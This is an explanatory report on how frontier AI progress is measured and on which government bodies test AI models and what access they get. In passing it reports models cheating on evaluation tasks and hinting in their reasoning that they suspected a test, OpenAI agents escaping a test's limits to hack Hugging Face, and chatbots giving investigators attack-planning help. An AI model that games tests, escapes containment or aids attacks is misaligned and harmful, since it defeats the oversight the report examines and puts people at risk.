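The biology figure is relative to the experts' score of 38% on those questions, so a model that beat them by 60% got about 61%. On questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, where experts scored 44%, the best models did almost 90% better. AISI also found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Models still failed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

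When the UK government announced the report, it said that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. AISI's internal studies support this, but AISI had not published most of the results. The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for novices carrying out the core laboratory tasks, which is a reason to treat the claim cautiously.

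Part of the improvement comes from better testing. AISI spent two weeks refining the tools and instructions around one model and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A trend across several years therefore reflects both better models and better elicitation.

### AISI's revised doubling time

The Trends Report put the doubling time for cyber tasks at roughly eight months and described this as an upper bound, so progress was probably at least that fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated 4.7 months. This estimate covered the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. The chart in the Trends Report went back to 2023, so part of the difference between the two estimates may come from the choice of period.

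AISI checked whether the new result depended on any one model. Leaving out any single model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests it did not. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and in May 2026 AISI said it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. As of 25 November 2026, its blog listed no second edition of the Trends Report.

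AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per task also affects the measured pace of progress. Recent models benefit most from a larger budget, so the cap lowers their scores more than those of older models. In July 2026 AISI reported that raising such caps changes how fast frontier AI appears to advance. Without the cap, though, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

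### The same models on different tasks

METR's revision of its tests shows how much a trend can depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the 50% horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because the estimates rose for newer models and fell for older ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

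METR considers the new tasks better overall. It removed or rewrote tasks with confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy opportunities for cheating, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. However, it had human timings for only five of the 31. If its estimates for the others are consistently too long, the strongest models' estimated horizons are too long as well.

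Equal proportional increases in the time tasks take humans may not be equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through this easier range between 2023 and 2025, so the scale may overstate how fast they improved in those years.

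### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, testers need tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it completes, and frontier models are failing fewer of the available tasks. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. One of METR's researchers called the measurement "extremely noisy".

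In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, follows METR's rule of excluding models above that limit when fitting the trend. This is statistically sensible, but the fitted trend can no longer show whether progress is speeding up among the strongest models.

Marcus replies that METR's tasks still have plenty of room to measure progress if one requires 80% success. That was true of METR's suite, where Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. But a stricter success rate would not have made AISI's cyber suite useful again, because the model completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

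Testers also have to decide how to count cheating. Suppose a model passes 6 of 10 eight-hour tasks but cheats on 3 of the 6. If the testers count cheating as success, the model's success rate is 60%, which suggests a 50% horizon above eight hours. If they count it as failure, the rate is 30%, and if they discard those attempts, it is 43%. Both lower rates put the horizon below eight hours. METR has people review suspicious runs and correct the scores, but with so few long tasks, a few of these decisions can change the result substantially.

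### Has progress accelerated?

METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The research organisation Epoch AI covers a wider range with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Epoch AI assigns each test a difficulty and each model a capability score, choosing the values that best fit the results. It can then compare models that took different tests.

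The index has no natural unit, but Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that Epoch puts progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year, which works out at one doubling every 4.3 months. AISI got 4.2 months when it fitted METR's 80% horizons from the same period. The two results agree partly because the rule of thumb comes from models METR had tested, but the agreement suggests that the two series differ less about speed than the public argument implies.

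METR's chart and Epoch's index can still give different results on acceleration, because exceptional programming ability raises a model's score more on METR's chart than on an index that also covers other skills. Mythos Preview was a large jump on METR's chart but, as Marcus notes, close to the trend on Epoch's index. Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the period examined. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. This result is compatible with progress speeding up once, around 2024, and then continuing at a steady pace.

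METR staff have since examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and found signs of a further acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on the company's version of the Epoch index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, in which case its own progress would have accelerated more than the frontier's. After August 2025, OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year, only 17% faster than Epoch's trend.

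People disagree about the pace partly because they can see different models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that view much harder to defend.

### Indicators that are not tests

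Officials can also track inputs to AI development, such as training compute, the computing power used to train a model. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute may explain Mythos, and that Anthropic may be unable to keep up such increases. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. If METR is right, an official who tracked only training compute would have missed the acceleration.

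METR's best guess was that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. This estimate is much weaker than the measurement of speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. The two findings do not flatly contradict each other, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

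Developers publish their own measures of how much AI contributes to research. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. This shows that researchers find the agents useful, but a company can spend more on agents without improving its models any faster. Staff opinion is even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees thought the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because how fast one person works is not the same as how fast the company progresses. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

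METR has also tried to measure AI's research contribution directly. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is the better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the best of them improved the speed by about 1.5%. These results cover one project, and stronger models have appeared since, but the measure includes the cost of failed ideas and computing time, which a staff survey leaves out.

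### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are more self-contained than most jobs and easier to assess, because a program can mark the answers. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the chart.

This criticism affects the horizons more than the doubling times. If METR's testers took three times as long as typical experts on every task, each horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. Kwa and colleagues also scored their tasks for "messiness", based on factors such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them as on the others. None of the tasks was as messy as an ordinary job, so progress on ordinary work could still be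 slower.

Better evidence comes from work inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly by type of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a training run to 25% on those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved, so the rise may not be due only to better models.

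We can make a rough comparison by applying METR's curve to these figures and representing each group by a task of middling length. On this basis, the 50% horizon grew from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months, doubling every five months, which is close to the pace on tests. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% estimates are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But Naam also got about 16 minutes from OpenAI's monthly data, after adjusting for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and found that the horizon had grown slowly since June. OpenAI's agents seem to have followed the pattern of Opus 4.5, improving more at long tasks than in reliability.

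Naam calculates that the 80% horizon expected from the index is 33 times longer than the one in OpenAI's real work and 41 times longer than the one in Google's. Part of this gap probably comes from differences in whose speed was used to set the task lengths. When Kwa and colleagues tested software problems from METR's own projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on somebody who already knows the work, this could reduce the 33-fold gap to roughly 2- to 7-fold. Naam is right that test horizons greatly overstate how long a task one can reliably delegate. His evidence that progress on real work is slow is weaker, because the 50% figures suggest the opposite.

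### How forecasts have fared

Kwa and colleagues' trend can be checked against a later result. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and doubling every 207 days, it predicts a horizon of about five hours for February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released that month. The prediction was probably too low, since it lies at the very bottom of the estimate's confidence interval, but the estimate is noisy enough to leave some doubt. AISI's trend, with a doubling time of 4.7 months, became too low even sooner, within about three months.

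Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, reaching 167 hours would take another 3.4 doublings. AI would get there in early 2028 at the original rate, or in mid-2027 at one doubling every 4.2 months. Both dates are earlier than the forecast range, so the forecast now looks too cautious for the kind of task METR uses.

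People who study the subject closely have also underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate was about 2 times, although 1.3 would not have surprised its team.

Other forecasts overestimated progress, at least on real work. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, projected that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. Naam finds that such tasks are more than 100 times longer than those AI reliably completes inside the companies. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the scenario used METR-style tasks, and *AI 2027* expected a gap between those tasks and real work.

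Forecasts of milestones are harder to score. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and its first *Research acceleration* post (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had met the goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents succeeded at about a third of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition does not include a success rate, so the announcement and the later result can both be true.

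## Which public bodies track frontier AI, and with what staff, money and independence?

When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, it relied on its own measurements. To check such claims, a government needs staff who can take their own measurements, and most governments have very few. The UK's AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, now called CAISI, is much smaller, although most of the leading AI companies are American. The EU's AI Office, unlike these two bodies, enforces a law, the AI Act.

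| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Test models, research risks and safeguards, advise government | Test American and foreign models, develop standards | Enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| Staff | Over 100 technical, plus policy and operations | Less than a third of AISI's | Over 125 in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy staff |
| Yearly money | £60 million planned for 2026/27 | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | Part of the European Commission's budget |
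| Publications | Test results, research, software | Model reports halted in June 2026 | Guidelines and a code of practice |
| Answers to | Cabinet Office ministers | Commerce Department, informally the White House | European Commission |

### How AISI grew

AISI grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even them. He announced the institute that November, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Within a year it had more than 30 technical staff.

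The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI had roughly 100 employees. AISI itself counts more than 100 technical staff, and it also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The institute should know its own size, so its full headcount is probably well above 100, but neither source gives an exact total.

The government has narrowed AISI's remit as the institute has grown. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said AISI would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The minister nevertheless said that the institute's work would not change. This was largely true of its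 testing, since AISI had already made cyber-attacks and chemical and biological misuse priorities in its first year.

### What AISI costs

Reported totals for AISI's funding look inconsistent, mainly because they cover different periods. DSIT (2025) gives the clearest account, with planned budgets of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The £240 million for those four years came from the government's June 2025 Spending Review, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported at the time.

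DSIT described this money as enough to maintain current operations. Even before inflation, it amounted to a 9% cut followed by three years without growth. Meanwhile, AISI was finding that models' hacking abilities doubled every few months.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million, and the Chancellor confirmed the sum in his Budget. The Treasury did not say how long the money is meant to last. If it covers the three financial years from April 2027, AISI's yearly budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million.

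The New York Times reported £360 million but gave no period, so the figure cannot be turned into a yearly budget. The newspaper may have counted spending since 2023. Adding £120 million to £240 million gives the same total, but the newspaper published its figure five months before the Treasury's announcement.

These figures exclude computing power. AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and a government starting its own institute would have to build or rent similar ones.

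### Recruiting on a government salary

AISI staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. That is a high salary in the British civil service, but many of them turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. The pension makes up a little of the difference. A DSIT job advertisement offers an employer contribution of 28.97%, or about £42,000 a year on the top salary if all of that salary is pensionable.

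AISI therefore recruits people partly by offering them influence. Its August 2026 advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, promises work in the heart of government with "direct lines to No. 10". Candidates to lead a line of research have had to present their own strategic vision for it at interview, which suggests that AISI gives recruits a real say in what it studies. Some staff describe their time there as a government "tour of duty".

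When people finish a tour of duty at AISI, they often go to work for the companies it tests. AISI also recruits from those companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Comparable expertise would be hard to find elsewhere, but somebody who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason not to offend it. There is no way to remove that conflict comparable to selling shares, as AISI's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, did with his stake in Anthropic after he joined, at considerable personal cost.

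### AISI moves to the centre of government

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as prime minister in July 2026. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which also took over AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations.

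The move brought AISI closer to the people who make decisions. In September, Leung became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 29 November the institute wrote directly to the prime minister, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. Few government research teams have such access. But Leung now advises on policy while helping to lead the body that supplies the evidence, so she may find it awkward to publish results that embarrass the government.

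Parliament has found it harder to get a response from AISI. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained in a letter that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. AISI is part of a government department, so ministers answer for it. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister about an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

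AISI also has no regulatory powers. It shares much of its research only with selected agencies and companies, so outsiders can check only part of the work. There can be good reasons for limiting access, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could itself be dangerous.

### The US centre in 2026

The American centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign models. It has kept some respected researchers, including Paul Christiano, who heads its AI safety work and once led alignment work on OpenAI's language models.

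Its leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre in the meantime. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

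The centre also became less open. In May the Commerce Department removed a section from its website, without explanation, about agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The centre did publish the DualChem chemistry questions with Scale AI in October, but test questions are a poor substitute for its own assessments of particular models.

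In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's tests seem to have had little influence even inside the government. According to Transformer, the centre apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls of June 2026 took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The outcome depended mostly on a contest among people with influence over the president. The episode is weaker evidence that a release caught the government by surprise, because some officials had apparently examined the model.

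### Closer to the White House

On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials under Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official cited problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the details remain uncertain.

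Critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress the centre's findings, perhaps to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

The first reading overstates how independent the centre still was. It was part of the Commerce Department when the White House removed Burns and the administration stopped its reports. The events of June, when people close to the president decided the outcome, give some support to the hope of greater influence. But Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials during the dispute, with little apparent effect, so better access alone may not achieve much.

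A testing body can apparently sit close to a country's leader and still publish. After Britain's AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, it released a detailed account of its own mistakes in the July incident. If CAISSI resumes publishing assessments, including ones inconvenient for the White House, the optimistic reading will be much more plausible. The Associated Press found no sign of this in November.

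### What a stronger US centre would cost

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for 2026. It also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, so it has about $15 million to spend this year. This explains why comparisons with the UK differ. The Associated Press puts the centre's allocation at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which fits a comparison of $10 million with £60 million (about $80 million). Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's, which fits a comparison of £66 million (about $88 million) with $15 million.

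In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. A House procedural limit was also an obstacle to the larger sum.

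The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has tried to estimate how much money the centre needs by costing the tasks the administration has already given it. The cheaper budget would pay for basic tests for the most serious risks. The full budget would pay for testing more models more often, studying foreign AI in depth and helping to shape international standards.

| Level of funding | Yearly amount |
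|---|---|
| Appropriated for 2026 | up to $10 million |
| House bill | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress, limited centre | $26 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| Institute for Progress, fully equipped centre | up to $84 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |

The bill would thus authorise less than the president had requested. The think tank assumes that each technical employee earns $195,200 a year and costs about $350,000 including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would employ at most 28 people and leave nothing for computing. In the full version, about $52 million would go on the main teams, enough for roughly 150 people, and the rest on management, support staff, contractors and computing. The largest single item is $24.6 million to develop tests and standards.

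The Institute for Progress also calculates that the US would need to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's effort as a share of total government spending. This comparison is weak because a test of GPT-6 Astra costs about the same in either country. The $84 million estimate is more useful because it is based on the work to be done, although several of its staffing assumptions are guesses.

Nobody in the federal government or the companies has to act on the centre's findings, and more money would not change that. The bill would mostly give the centre a more secure basis for its existing work, and it also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some members of Congress have considered moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department's mission is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

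### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, and the AI Act made it responsible for the rules on general-purpose models. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, including many lawyers, economists and policy officials. The office also works on innovation and research, and only part of it deals with the safety of frontier models, so its total headcount overstates its size relative to AISI.

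The office draws on outside experts to make up for this. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel, which a Commission regulation of March 2025 limited to 60 members. Members must be independent of AI companies, and the panel can send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Nobody has to agree with an alert, but it lets scientists raise dangers that the office's own staff have missed.

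The Commission also buys in evaluation work. In 2025 it invited bids for six contracts worth about €9 million in total. Five each covered one type of risk, such as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, or loss of control over AI, and the sixth covered software for testing agents. Specialist firms can start faster than a public body that first has to recruit, but the office still needs enough technical staff to specify the tests, notice poor work and defend the results if a company challenges them.

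### Other countries

Several countries have set up smaller institutes, which differ more than their names suggest. Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute. The centre tests models and has led joint tests with other countries. Japan's institute, housed in a public technology agency since 2024, also tests models and publishes guidance on testing them. South Korea placed its institute in a state-funded electronics research centre in 2024, and the institute has also taken part in joint tests.

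Canada started its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, much of it for research by outside scientists. Australia opened its own in 2026. Both countries have helped with joint tests, but neither has published a body of frontier model evaluations comparable to AISI's.

India and China rely on networks of organisations. India's institute coordinates work at universities and other partner organisations, and it has concentrated on research and tools more than on testing new frontier models. China's AI Safety and Development Association brings together existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies. Some of these test models themselves, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has published risk assessments of Chinese and American systems. A foreign government looking for the Chinese equivalent of AISI would have to deal with several organisations.

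### What the institutes share

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding countries included the UK, the US, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia, but not India or China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. Members mostly work on how to test models and have no joint power over companies.

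The network's early exercises mainly compared methods. Several institutes ran similar tests on the same model and looked at why their results differed. In 2025 they tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. They used several languages because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. Small differences in set-up could change the results, so scores from different institutes are hard to compare unless each institute publishes how it ran the test.

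AISI and CAISI have also worked together under an agreement to share research and testing. They jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Open-weight models suit such cooperation because each institute can run its own copy without asking the developer. With a closed model, an institute may have promised the company not to share what it learns.

The partnership has been uneven. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety information on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is consistent with AISI's larger staff and budget, but it doesn't prove that CAISI found nothing, because the companies may have left out confidential results.

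Countries with no testers of their own can still use the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides its secretariat. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. The report reviews existing evidence and includes no new tests, so officials get an expert summary, but a slow one. The 2026 edition does not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later.

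### Should governments do the testing themselves?

The best argument for testing inside government is that some of the work depends on classified knowledge. Testers may need to know how a weapon works to judge whether a model could help build it. Government staff can also brief a minister the same day, and they do not rely on AI companies for business. Sunak made the broader case to The New York Times: "Companies can’t be left to mark their own homework."

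A US government agency crash-tests cars itself and publishes the data, as the Associated Press points out. But the agency can buy a car like anybody else, whereas a tester needs the developer's cooperation to examine a frontier model before release. Companies can limit what independent evaluators see, or stop using them. They can also withhold models from AISI, so a public body is in a much stronger position than those evaluators only if the law gives it access.

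The strongest argument for outside evaluators is what happened in the US in 2026, when the administration replaced the centre's leadership and stopped its reports within a few months. The nonprofit METR continued to publish that year, including its assessment of Anthropic in October. Outside organisations can also pay more than the civil service, and it is easier to set up several of them to check each other's results.

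However, if METR had depended on the US government instead of private donors, the administration could have ended its contract as easily as it removed Burns. Depending on the companies can also threaten an evaluator's independence. Under a draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the centre would license independent auditors and frontier companies would have to use one, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. If companies are allowed to choose and pay their auditor, strict auditors risk losing work to lenient ones.

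Donated computing can create a similar dependence. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is less troubling than it would be for AISI, because the lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to assess those companies. A testing body that relied on such gifts would find it harder to publish results that damage its donors.

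Most governments would do best to keep their own core team and pay several outside evaluators on multi-year contracts that guarantee the right to publish. The core team would handle classified work, choose the questions and repeat some of the outside tests. AISI already does part of this. It has more than £15 million for research grants and announced in February 2026 that it funds 60 outside projects on keeping AI systems' behaviour in line with people's intentions. The US could not do much of this on $10 million a year, because a team of at most 28 people would struggle to both test the main models and supervise contractors.

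## What can governments make AI developers show them?

In Britain and the United States, developers give government testers access to frontier models voluntarily, so those governments can examine only what the developers let them see. The European Union has been able to demand information and access since August 2026. California requires the largest developers to report some dangers to the state.

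### Levels of access

Anyone can test the public product. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, covertly sought help from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in planning an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that they got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They combined this information with outside sources and their own experience to assemble plans that the office considered largely viable. They ran too few trials to compare the products, but Congress learned what a member of the public might get. But such a test comes after release, and a refusal may show only that a filter worked.

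Pre-deployment access lets an outside tester examine a model before its public release, so the developer has time to fix any problems the tester finds. A tester who sees several versions can also check whether the fixes worked. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said that by September 2025 it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, early versions of its safeguards and data from its classifiers, and had changed its defences in response to their findings.

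Testing a model with its safeguards switched off shows what an attacker could do after getting around them. Comparing the results with those of the protected model shows how much the safeguards matter. If the protected model helps with 2 of 100 dangerous requests and the unprotected one helps with 60, nearly all the protection comes from the safeguards, and a good jailbreak would undo it. If the unprotected model helps with only 3, a jailbreak is much less worrying.

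The next level is the model's recorded reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. Companies often show users only a summary. The full text can show that a model suspected it was being tested or looked for a way to cheat, although it is not a complete record of the model's reasoning.

A tester with access to the weights can retrain the model to see how easily somebody could remove its refusals or add a dangerous skill, and can study the activity inside the network for signs that the model is hiding an ability. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so companies guard them closely, but companies can let testers run experiments on company computers without handing over a copy.

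Finally, a company may internally use models it has not released and may never release. Testers who can examine these models learn what AI is coming, how the company controls it and whether it speeds up the company's own research. AISI has tested leading models before release with some safeguards off, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how developers train the models.

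### Mythos Preview: six days from announcement to findings

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the US that received the model for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Without that access, other governments would have had to rely largely on Anthropic's own account of the model.

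A legal procedure with formal requests and deadlines would hardly have been faster. Anthropic also had reasons to cooperate, since AISI's testers find weaknesses that companies can fix, and an independent result made Anthropic's warning more credible. A company has less reason to invite testers who might delay a profitable release, and if it declines, a government that relies on voluntary access has no recourse.

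The arrangement still worked two months later. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been among the few bodies able to examine Mythos and Fable before their launch, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### How Britain lost access and got it back

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), and giving it that power would require legislation. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. According to a report relayed in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a Commons committee that Anthropic had given no organisation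 outside the US access. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the same official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

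The White House then reversed its ban, according to a Telegraph report that Butcher (2026) passed on in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* on 11 October. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not promise that the testing would continue. The Indian Express reported his warning that a country using technology developed elsewhere must be "clear-eyed" about how long any such arrangement will last.

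Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the trouble with Mythos 5.1 had begun more than three weeks earlier. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, so outsiders cannot tell which models AISI missed. But both companies launched new models on 22 September, and if AISI did not get those until October, it was too late to influence their safeguards before release.

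The American reason has some merit. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, defenders need time to repair them, and every additional tester slightly raises the risk of a leak. But British hospitals and ministries use much of the same software and need the warning just as early. AISI could test a model at the same time as the US agencies without delaying American repairs.

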